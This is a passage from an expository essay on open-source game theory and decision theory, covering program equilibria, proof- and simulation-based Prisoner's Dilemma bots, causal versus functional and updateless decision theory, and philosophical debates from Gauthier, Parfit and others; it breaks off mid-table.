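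It is unclear how far the bounded results extend. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their unbounded programs have bounded counterparts for which the theorems hold with suitable limits. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing results in logic were enough to prove this for every modal agent. Even the outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD was an open problem. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but a proof seems to require reasoning about one program's search running out while the other program cannot prove that it will.

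The limits also make DUPOC defect against a cooperative opponent if the opponent's code is too tangled for a short proof that it cooperates. This could be a problem for X, which evaluates four substitutes and runs a check before it acts. The search time may be a less serious problem than it seems, because the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs go through strings. Alphabetical order takes exponential time, but if both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish almost at once.

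### Running the opponent

A program can avoid proofs by simulating its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never stop. Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes and extends. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program with its own source code as input and copies the result.

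When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but with probability 1 the chain ends when one of the programs cooperates without running a simulation. Each earlier program then copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average, including the original program.

Suppose that Y cooperates with probability c when it reads this program. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to Y and defecting adds 1, so Y's expected payoff is

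2(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

This increases with c if ε is below 0.5. When ε is 0.05, Y gets 2 by always cooperating and 1.1 by always defecting. The program does slightly worse against DefectBot, averaging 0.95 instead of 1. It also shares FairBot's weakness of cooperating with CooperateBot.

Simulation uses Y's response to the program's real code, so it doesn't require the assumption that Y would treat a substitute the same way. It also works on opponents that are hard to prove things about, such as large neural networks. The program still behaves like CooperateBot occasionally, but only to end the chain of simulations.

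With three players, however, the method breaks down. Each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those simulations would start 2 − 2ε more on average. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.9, so the number of simulations tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, which lowers their counts and guarantees that the process ends. The simulated programs can't tell that they are in a simulation, since they read the same source code and only their random input differs.

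With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any jointly achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it to. Simulation is more robust than CliqueBot's method of comparing source code, but Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, it can't sustain all the payoffs that comparing source code can.

### Tournaments and language models

Programs in tournaments have struggled to use their opponents' code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, analysing programs was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a 2014 successor gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents. The 2026 game goes further by replacing code with strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets.

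Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can make one of the deductions that code substitution requires. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate with a constant cooperator in all ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names and comments were missing, and 84.2% of the time when every identifier was a meaningless string. Newer models are much stronger, so these figures are not an upper limit. Strategies with random behaviour were harder to classify. The researchers got the correct answers by running each strategy against the cooperator, and a tournament program could often do the same.

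In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs that received each other's code. Each pair played ten games of ten rounds, and the models could rewrite their programs between games after seeing the opponent's previous version. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on simple strategies that responded to the opponent's past moves, mostly variants of tit-for-tat. A program in a one-shot game has no past moves to respond to, so these results are weak evidence of how well the models would do there.

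*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) examines what happens when programs can only partly see how their opponents behave. In a library of eight programs, mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. But whenever full cooperation is also an equilibrium outcome, all the simulated populations reach it as the more successful programs spread.

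## Choosing a program compared with running one

X went wrong against PickyBot and LenientBot because it calculated how they would respond to some other program, while they read X's own code. The programmer who writes X does not have this problem, because after working out how Y would respond to CooperateBot, the programmer can submit CooperateBot, and Y will then read CooperateBot's code.

### The programmer's calculation

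Let Z be any program the programmer could submit. The text of Z causes both outputs, because the game runs Z to get one of them and Y reads Z to produce the other. A programmer who knows Y therefore chooses the Z that maximises

U(Z(Y), Y(Z)).

This is an ordinary causal calculation in which the programmer intervenes on the submitted text and the change affects the payoff through both paths. A causal decision theorist can accept it, provided Y has not yet read anything when the programmer chooses. Code substitution is the same calculation with Z limited to constant programs, except that X performs it while Y still reads X.

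The next table gives the highest payoff a programmer can get against each of six known opponents. The last two columns give the payoffs to a running program that uses output substitution and to one that uses code substitution with constant programs and no check.

| Opponent Y | A best program to submit | Programmer gets | Output substitution gets | Code substitution gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | CooperateBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |
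| CliqueBot | CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PickyBot | CooperateBot | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| TrollBot | one that cooperates only with DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| LenientBot | DefectBot with an extra space | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| JustBot | one that cooperates only with FairBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The programmer can get a payoff of 3 against TrollBot, which rewards cooperation with DefectBot, by submitting a program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against everyone else. Neither running program can do this, because its code already makes it defect against DefectBot.

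A programmer who is unsure about Y can weight each possible opponent by its probability. If the other programmer is also deciding what to submit, choosing the programs is itself a game between the two programmers.

### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analysed this game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs, so neither player would do better by submitting a different one. In his example, two programs decide whether to open their owners' private disk space to the public. Each owner would rather have both spaces open than both closed, but would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open.

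If both programmers submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the programmer who switched gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's early work on computers, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

His main theorem covers games with any number of players. A player's threat point is the most that player can get when all the others try to hold the payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, the best reply to a defector. Take any strategies, possibly randomised, that give every player at least their threat point. Tennenholtz proves that some program equilibrium leads the players to use them. Everyone submits the same program, which works like this:

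1. It stores the agreed strategy for each player, and the strategies the others would use to punish that player.
2. It compares every other player's program with its own text.
3. If one of them differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.
4. If they all match, it plays its own agreed strategy.

Some of these equilibria are unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shared program could make the second player always cooperate and the first player defect half the time. The first programmer then averages 2.5 and the second averages 1. The second has no reason to submit something else, because the punishment would leave them with at most 1. Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium. The theorem shows which combinations are stable, but not which one to expect.

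Critch and colleagues call the game between the programs G and the game between their designers G′. They caution against assuming that the designers are in equilibrium in G′, because people often fail to predict how a single pair of programs will play. In a related model by Kalai and coauthors, the designers randomise rather than the programs doing so, and they can choose whether to make their programs readable.

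It matters that the players exchange programs rather than abstract strategies. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, points out that, strictly speaking, no game can let players see each other's strategies before they act. Suppose each player has n strategies, and a strategy can be any rule that assigns one of two actions to each of the opponent's strategies. There are 2^n such rules, which is always more than n. Programs avoid this contradiction because most such rules have no program that computes them. Wärneryd's solution lets each player see only which broad class the opponent's strategy belongs to, which is enough to get arbitrarily close to any achievable payoffs that respect the players' threat points.

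### Vaniver's table

In 2012 a LessWrong reader called Vaniver argued that causal decision theory could already handle orthonormal's tournament, as long as it compared whole strategies instead of single actions. Vaniver drew up a table of outcomes with three strategies for each side. Here it is with payoffs filled in, X's first:

| | Y is CooperateBot | Y is DefectBot | Y is CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
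| X is CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| X is DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| X is CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The table has two equilibria, a pair of DefectBots and a pair of CliqueBots. Vaniver found the equilibria and picked the best, which leads to mutual cooperation. A causal decision theorist can choose CliqueBot without assuming that the other side will play an equilibrium, because CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot in every column and better in the last. If the other side submits CliqueBot with probability q and DefectBot otherwise, submitting CliqueBot is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, while submitting DefectBot is worth 1.

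At first orthonormal agreed, writing that a clever causal program could consider which mathematical object to output, instead of just whether to cooperate or defect. Some of those objects would cooperate with their counterparts. orthonormal later marked the passage as false. A running causal program treats its output as separate from whatever its opponent reads or predicts. Under that assumption, Y's move is the same whichever object the program outputs, and an object that always defects does better by the usual margin of 1, so the program still defects.

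Vaniver asked how it could be sensible to treat the output as separate when the opponent has the source code. In Vaniver's diagram of the tournament, the decisions are what code to write for X, Y and the game, and all three affect the outputs of X and Y. Changing X's code can change Y's output, so causal decision theory takes that effect into account. orthonormal replied that causal decision theory does treat the output as separate, whether or not that is sensible.

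Vaniver and orthonormal were talking about different decisions. Vaniver's diagram is right for the programmer, who decides what text to submit. orthonormal's description is right for X, which starts running after Y already has its text and can only return an action. In one of Vaniver's examples, Y is a CliqueBot. Suppose X draws up the table while it is running. Only the last column applies, and its best entry is 2, in the bottom row, so X cooperates. But Y compares the texts, finds that X is not a CliqueBot, and defects, so X gets 0. A programmer who chose the same row would have submitted CliqueBot and got 2.

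orthonormal also worried about the size of such tables. With the four substitutes from the full procedure, an opponent can respond in 16 different patterns, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to assign an action to each pattern. Vaniver replied that orthonormal's own program has to work out much the same facts about its opponent. Either way, the cost of the calculation doesn't affect who is in a position to act on it.

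So causal decision theory is a good guide for entrants choosing a program for the tournament. Against most opponents in the first table, using it well involves not entering a program that follows causal decision theory.

### An agent that rewrites itself

The tournament's rules forbid programs to edit themselves. Without that rule, one agent could be both programmer and program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a causal decision theorist with the following schedule:

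1. At time 1, the agent can rewrite its own code.
2. At time 2, somebody copies it.
3. At time 3, the agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves.
4. At time 4, they play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At time 1, the agent's code causally determines the code its copy will have. If the agent leaves its code unchanged, both will defect and it will get a payoff of 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewrite.

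At time 3, the copy already exists, so the agent can no longer affect its opponent's code by changing its own. By the usual causal calculation, defecting comes out ahead by 1. An agent that missed its chance to change its code at time 1 now rejects the same change, even though its goals and decision theory are the same at both times.

Soares and Fallenstein think the later advice is sometimes right. Someone who could edit only one of the two agents after the copying, and wanted that agent to do well, should make it defect. But they object that the agent at time 3 reasons as if it were in this position, although its copy is reasoning the same way and will reach the same result.

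A causal decision theorist that could adopt any decision procedure at time t would choose one that takes, from then on, whatever actions a causal calculation made at t would favour. This successor does well in problems like Newcomb's that begin after t and badly in those that began before, so it is neither an ordinary causal decision theorist nor a general-purpose cooperator.

For example, suppose an agent rewrites itself on a Tuesday and later meets two equally accurate predictors with identical pairs of boxes. One predictor copied the agent's code on Monday, and the other copied it on Wednesday. The rewrite could influence the Wednesday predictor's prediction, so the new program takes one box there and gets 100. It couldn't influence the Monday predictor's prediction, so the program takes both boxes there. The Monday predictor could foresee the rewrite and its results from the old code,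 so it left the opaque box empty, and the program gets 1.

### Retro-blackmail

This weakness is dangerous for an agent if somebody has kept its original code. Soares and Fallenstein's retro-blackmail problem is a version of their virus example in which the researcher has the agent's original code. In this version, the agent can also rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. As before, the virus costs the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million, and the researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay.

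The agent should clearly rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher could work out from the original code that the agent would do so, and would not release the virus. But a causal decision theorist looks at it this way:

1. The researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which a rewrite now cannot affect.
2. If the researcher has predicted a rewrite, there will be no virus, and rewriting gains nothing.
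3. If the researcher has predicted no rewrite, the virus will come. An agent that can still pay will lose $100 million, while one that has committed itself to refusing will lose $150 million.

On this reasoning, the rewrite never helps and may cost $50 million. If r is the agent's probability that the researcher has predicted no rewrite, the expected cost is $50 million × r. Soares and Fallenstein note that it is consistent for r to be 1, and that the agent would then pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite. If it did so and then met the demand, it would lose $149 million in all, while an agent that welcomed the rewrite would lose nothing.

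Rewriting itself sooner would not have helped an agent that started out with causal decision theory, even at the first moment it ran, because its original code already existed by then. Only the programmer could have changed that code by an ordinary causal route.

### Acting as the best program would

An agent could avoid all this if it acted as the best program would, even if it never had a chance to become that program. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a similar view for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he calls a player transparent if others can see its intentions completely. People are at least translucent, since others can often predict what they will do. Gauthier argued that people benefit from being trustworthy, because others won't make mutually beneficial agreements with anyone they expect to break them. He counted an act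 as rational if it comes from a disposition that is beneficial to have.

The strategy he recommended, constrained maximisation, is to cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return, and to defect otherwise. A program following this rule might never reach a decision against its own copy. Peter Danielson, who treated the question as one of designing agents, wrote an approximation that does. It cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot, and defects against DefectBot. His alternative, reciprocal cooperation, adds the condition that the other player would defect in response to defection. It therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3, while constrained maximisation gets 2.

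Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010), agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do. Soares and Fallenstein regard it as close to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. One of the two ideas behind Dai's theory is policy selection, in which the agent picks the best complete rule from observations to actions, then takes the action that rule assigns to its actual observation.

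In the original virus example, the best policy is to refuse, and an agent following it refuses even if it somehow finds that the virus has been released. Soares and Fallenstein offer a general argument for choosing among policies. An agent that does so can always choose to respond to each observation as an ordinary agent would, but an ordinary agent can't always imitate the best policy.

This argument assumes that the agent evaluates the policies correctly. If it judges them only by the causal effects of adopting them now, it still pays in the retro-blackmail problem. The researcher made the prediction from the agent's old code, so the agent treats it as fixed under every policy. Choosing policies instead of actions therefore solves only part of the problem.

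In the master's thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett tries to solve the rest without giving up causal dependence. In policy-based causal decision theory, the causal model includes a node for the agent's policy, which determines both what the agent does and what anyone who has studied the agent will predict. The agent evaluates an action by intervening on its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction therefore changes with the policy, and the agent takes one box.

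The policy plays the same part here as the submitted text does in the programmer's calculation, but the two are not interchangeable, because PickyBot responds to a program's text and many texts can implement the same policy. To predict PickyBot's move, the agent would also need to know what code it would have under each policy. Jessica Taylor's notion of policy-dependent source code concerns this dependence.

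One of the three objections Barnett answers is that an agent cannot choose its policy, because the policy does the choosing. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of pairs, each matching a problem with an action, so an agent that is free to choose an action in a problem is free to choose that part of its policy. This is reasonable, but as Barnett acknowledges, a causal decision theorist can agree and still deny that what follows from a change of policy is relevant to the decision. By taking one box, X makes it true that X has a one-boxing policy, but it doesn't follow that X causes whatever the predictor found in its code yesterday.

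Critics also say that the theory changes the problem, since what an agent would have liked to be before the prediction is irrelevant once the boxes are full. Barnett replies that the theory still ranks the actions in the original problem and differs only in how it evaluates them. This describes the theory accurately, but it gives critics who reject that method of evaluation no reason to be satisfied.

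The remaining objection uses an example that Barnett developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year the gym offered a $100 discount to anyone who preregistered. The agent can't remember whether it preregistered, and assigns probability p to having done so. Joining gains it $50 if it preregistered and loses it $50 if it didn't, so the expected value in dollars is 100p − 50. It should therefore join only if p is above 0.5. Preregistering was a good idea, since an agent that preregistered and then joined would gain $50, but an agent that probably forgot to preregister should not act as if it had.

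The example refutes the principle that it is always rational to act as though one had made every commitment worth making. It is a weaker objection to cooperating with an opponent that reads code, because the gym gives its discount to people who sent in a form, regardless of what they are disposed to do this year, whereas Y bases its move on what X's code will make X do. To distinguish these cases, a theory that recommends acting on the best policy must specify which past facts depend on the policy.

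### Rational irrationality

Causal decision theorists accept that an agent may benefit from being the kind that one-boxes. As Barnett describes Joyce's view, two-boxers may wish they had the one-boxer's options, but they don't have them. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends the same distinction against Gauthier, arguing that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

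Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and becomes disposed to carry out threats, hoping to enslave the other. The other becomes disposed to ignore threats, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. The second person's disposition was worth acquiring, but acting on it now means they both die.

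Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made its life go better. Parfit responded by changing the story so that the disposition saved the second person's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make this person's life go better, so under Gauthier's revised view, it is still rational to refuse the coconut and die.

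Gauthier could instead say that the disposition must be beneficial at the time of acting. This answers the coconut case but weakens his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits a person who is negotiating an agreement, but once the other side has done its part, that person would often benefit from losing the disposition just long enough to break the promise. The same difficulty arises in Soares and Fallenstein's schedule, where cooperating is worth programming in before the copying but no longer seems worth it afterwards.

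Parfit argues that an act does not become rational just because the agent's own dispositions make every alternative causally impossible. This is especially important for deterministic programs, which can return only what their code produces. If having no alternative made an act rational, every output of every such program would be rational.

Parfit also objects to inferring that a theory is true because accepting it is beneficial. In an early version of his argument, Gauthier started from the standard view that an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He argued that accepting his own view instead would be better for people, so it is rational for them to accept it by the standard view. Shelly Kagan objected that the two views are incompatible, so Gauthier's is false if the standard view is true, and that if the standard view is false, its recommendation doesn't prove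 Gauthier's view.

Kagan's objection also applies to anyone who argues that causal decision theory must be mistaken because it recommends its own replacement. Soares and Fallenstein's cases establish the practical point that causal decision theory is a poor theory to write into an agent whose code others will read, but they can't show by themselves that the theory is mistaken. Parfit would not disagree with the practical point. He stresses that the standard view also recommends acquiring the best dispositions, and that he and Gauthier differ only over whether the resulting acts are rational.

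His most useful example for the case of programs comes from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him, and the robber prepares to leave. While drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts does not protect the man any further. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it comes from an advantageous disposition.

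This seems decisive against the general claim that every act from a good disposition is rational, but it is weaker against the claim that X should cooperate with an opponent that predicts it. The robber responds to the drug and would leave no matter what the man did with his manuscripts. An accurate predictor responds to the output that X is choosing, so if X's code leads it to predict cooperation, X will not defect. A causal decision theorist will say that the prediction is still in the past. But the robber example doesn't help to show that this is what matters, because the robber's departure doesn't depend, causally or otherwise, on what the man does with his manuscripts.

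### A different game

In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), the game theorist Ken Binmore rejects Gauthier's argument at an earlier stage, denying that people can reliably signal their dispositions to one another. Game theorists call the belief that they can the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and Binmore says that any newspaper contains enough examples of successful deceit to refute it. Charles Darwin had already considered and rejected it. The objection has some force against Gauthier's account of people, but it doesn't affect the tournament, where the rules make every program readable.

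Binmore was interested in players with readable Gödel numbers, but Barasz and colleagues note that he considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. These positions are compatible if choosing a readable program is a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, also calls the game in which players submit programs an alternative game. Vaniver's table supports this distinction. Defecting dominates cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the table DefectBot never does better than CliqueBot, and it does worse when the opponent is a CliqueBot. A cooperative equilibrium between programmers is therefore no evidence that a player in the original game should cooperate.

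The objection is correct, and it limits Vaniver's argument for causal decision theory. If the programmers are playing a different game, the theory's success for them does not show that it works well for X, which still has two possible outputs and an opponent that has read its code. Human players face the same difficulty with conditional strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player may form an intention that the other can see, but the other has no reason to expect the player to carry it out if the player would do better by ignoring it. A programmer can remove that doubt by submitting code that will run as written. X is that code, and whether it should treat Y's move as fixed depends on what would have to be different for X to return a different output.

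## Changing the output wherever the program is computed

One answer is that X's code wouldn't have to change. If X uses no randomness, its code and input determine its output, just as two numbers determine their sum. X can therefore keep its code fixed and suppose that the result of this computation is a. Then X and every copy of X with the same input output a, and anyone who has predicted X correctly has predicted a. This supposition is a logical counterfactual, because only one output is logically possible for X and X has to consider the others too.

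Write y_a for the move Y makes on this supposition. X chooses the a that maximises

U(a, y_a).

Output substitution uses Y(X) in place of y_a, and code substitution uses Y(A_a). Anyone with Y's code can find either move by running Y on the text of X or A_a, provided that Y halts. Running Y cannot reveal y_a for an action a that X does not take, because Y then reads X's real text and returns its actual move.

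### From Dai's question to a decision rule

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked what follows if a program S returns one output on a given input instead of another. The computational consequences are limited to programs that call S as a subroutine, which receive the new output and continue from it. The logical consequences extend to programs that call a different subroutine, if that subroutine always gives the same output as S, returns only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S only on some inputs.

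One of Dai's examples is a game called counterfactual mugging. If a fair coin lands heads, somebody asks the program for $100. If it lands tails, a predictor pays the program $10,000, but only if it predicts that the program would have paid on heads. The program has to examine the predictor's code and estimate how much the prediction depends on its choice. A policy of paying costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. Dai left the estimate to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and did not say how it would work.

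Dai wrote the post, which became the basis of updateless decision theory, because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish timeless decision theory soon. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky (2010) and, independently, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012) with the underlying idea that a counterfactual should change the logical output of the agent's algorithm and not just the physical output of its hardware. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gave this idea an explicit rule, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

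The causal and functional rules look much alike:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(F = a))

E(V) is the expected payoff, x is what the agent has observed, and do(...) is an intervention. Act is the agent's physical action. F is a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of its own decision function, given its beliefs and observations. The agent can refer to F without knowing its value, so the rule isn't circular.

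Both rules need a graph showing which variables depend on which. In Newcomb's problem, the functional graph has two paths from F to the payoff:

F → X's act → payoff

F → P's prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

Causal decision theory intervenes on the act, which lies on only one of the two paths from F, so the prediction does not change. Functional decision theory intervenes on F itself, which changes both the act and the prediction.

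### A predictor, a copy and a gene

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If F is one-boxing, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. If F is two-boxing, the box is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1 = 2. X therefore takes one box.

An agent that reasons this way can foresee that it will one-box, and so be nearly certain that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it still shouldn't take both boxes, because considering two-boxing means supposing that F outputs two-boxing, and on that supposition the box is probably empty. The agent was confident that the box is full only because it expected F to output one-boxing, which it is no longer assuming.

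When X plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, both programs run the same code on the same text, so F determines both acts. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so X cooperates. X doesn't need a list of substitute programs to reach this result.

Evidential decision theory gives the same figures in these two cases, but different ones for the smoker whose gene causes both her cancer and her desire to smoke. The gene does not compute her decision, so her risk of cancer is the same whichever output she supposes, and she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with two calculators. Any two working calculators must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

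Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether an agent could avoid impossible suppositions by imagining that it used a different decision function. Their variant, FDT′, calculates how well the agent would do with each function on a list and imitates the best. This is a general form of code substitution, and they argue that it gains nothing, because the predictor examined the agent's real function. For the prediction to match the act, the agent would have to imagine that predictors of its real function predict as if it behaved like the function on the list, which is another logical counterfactual. Code substitution with constant programs assumes this match, so it was reliable only against some opponents.

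### An opponent that reads the code without running it

Much depends on when the graph should have an arrow from F to Y's move. The easiest case is when Y runs X's code and acts on the result. Even then, the supposition is that Y carries out the same instructions as before but the last one produces a different output. Some step would have to go differently, and the supposition does not specify which. This matters little if Y uses only the result.

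If Y analyses X's text instead of running it, there may be no result to replace. PickyBot cooperates only if it reads the exact text of CooperateBot. X's text is unchanged under the supposition, so PickyBot defects whichever output X considers. LenientBot defects only if it reads the exact text of DefectBot, so it cooperates whichever output X considers. In both cases y_a is Y(X), and the rule reduces to output substitution. X defects against both, getting 1 against PickyBot and 3 against LenientBot.

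FairBot is harder, because it searches Peano Arithmetic for a proof that X cooperates. There are two ways to carry through the supposition that X outputs a:

- Every fact about which proofs exist stays as it is. FairBot's search then ends the same way for both actions, so X defects.
- Peano Arithmetic still proves the output of every program that halts. A proof of cooperation then exists if X cooperates and not if X defects. X compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

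Each version keeps some facts true and gives up others. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly want cooperation here, since they require the agent to imagine changes in everything that depends on its function's output, and in nothing else. But the requirement gives no method for finding those dependencies in FairBot's code. They call working them out perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Other predictors have even less to do with X's computation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines one who goes by nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Such a predictor could beat chance, which is enough to create a Newcomb problem, but an agent following functional decision theory would apparently treat the connection as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the intuition in favour of one-boxing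 does not depend on how the predictor works.

Abram Demski suggested to him that the theory could accept two-boxing in these cases. This is the consistent answer for programs, because a predictor that goes by the programmer's nationality would have made the same prediction whatever X returned, just as PickyBot would have defected whatever X returned. But supporters can then no longer argue for the theory just by pointing out that one-boxers get rich, because one-boxers also get rich in these cases, where the theory would two-box.

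### Acting on what follows from an assumed output

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) offers a way for X to reason about such opponents without imagining any change in their analysis. He writes Newcomb's problem as a program with no inputs, in which agent() makes the choice and agent2() makes the prediction. The two always have the same output, though their code may look nothing alike. When a reader asked why the agent could not just replace the call to itself with each action in turn and run the result, Nesov pointed to this example, in which the replacement would leave agent2() unchanged.

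He concludes that the agent should not rely on a list of the places where its choice matters, even if the problem supplies one. It should infer them from the code. With the sums used here and an accurate predictor, X looks for a proof of this statement:

If X one-boxes, the payoff is 100, and if X two-boxes, the payoff is 1.

When X finds the proof, it one-boxes. Nesov calls the statement a moral argument because proving it is X's reason to act. Only the half about one-boxing has to give the real payoff, because X one-boxes.

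On this account, X adds the supposition "X outputs C" to what it knows about both programs and works out what follows. If X knows that Y analyses programs correctly, it can infer that Y concluded "C". X treats the supposition as information rather than as a change to Y's analysis, so it doesn't have to ask which step of the analysis would have gone differently.

Nesov called this approach ambient decision theory. It is a variant of updateless decision theory that replaces Dai's mathematical intuition with formal logic. It works only while X cannot prove what it will do, so it needs a safeguard, such as the chicken rule, against spurious counterfactuals. Nesov's procedure lets X decide but does not define y_a in general, because an observer who already knows X's output cannot use it to work out what Y would have done if that output had been different.

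### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to make updateless decision theory exact. The graphical version has a node for the agent's algorithm. The agent sets this node to each available policy, passes the change along the graph's arrows and picks the policy with the best result. It is difficult to draw the arrows because the other player may be running the same algorithm in a different programming language or in scrambled code.

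Finding every copy would not be enough. Suppose that Y makes the same move as X 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the right graph, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so X cooperates. If the graph includes only exact copies, it has no arrow to Y's move, and X defects. An opponent with a rough model of X that does not contain X's algorithm is even harder to place in the graph.

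The proof-based version treats the whole environment as a program instead of using a graph. It starts with the best outcome and works down, as Benson-Tilsen's program did, looking for a policy that Peano Arithmetic proves would lead to that outcome. In the retro-blackmail problem, a researcher with the agent's original code releases a virus only if they expect the agent to pay. The best outcome is to lose nothing. Refusing provably leads to that outcome, because the instance of the agent in the researcher's reasoning would refuse too, and no such proof exists for paying. So the agent refuses, whereas an agent using causal decision theory would pay. The proof links the agent's choice to the researcher's reasoning, so nobody has to mark that reasoning as a place where the choice matters.

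This version requires a halting oracle, and it can fail to find useful proofs when outcomes are random or other agents are searching for proofs about it. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game of Slepnev's in which a person and the program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each player gets their own number in dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The person has heard that the program is a powerful predictor, and writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1. The person chose 9 by reasoning about the program, but only in a general way, so it is unclear whether the 9 should change when the program supposes a different output.

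Replacing proofs with probabilities brings back an earlier problem, because an output that the program is certain not to return has probability 0. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when a fixed algorithm returns something else, and how that failure affects other algorithms. They leave open whether a satisfactory answer exists.

### Separate nodes for the decision and the policy

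MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, place the competing theories in one formalism. A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable a second node for the mechanism that governs it. The mechanism behind a decision D is the agent's policy, π. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from π to D, and another runs from π to the mechanism behind the prediction. The theories then differ in what they do to the graph:

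- Evidential decision theory conditions on the decision: E(U | D = d, Obs).
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the decision: E(U | do(D = d), Obs).
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the policy and does not condition on what the agent has observed: E(U | do(π = p)).

Functional decision theory also needs a different kind of graph, as the game against a copy shows. In a physical causal graph, the shared source code is a common cause of both players' policies. Intervening on one player's policy changes what that player's copy of the code produces but not what the other copy produces. In what MacDermott and colleagues call a logical-causal graph, the intervention changes what every copy produces, so an arrow runs from X's policy to its twin's.

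A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes separates the theories further. The predictor fills the larger box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. The combinations give six theories. "Updateful" theories condition on what the agent sees, and "updateless" theories choose a policy without conditioning on it.

| Theory | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
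|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
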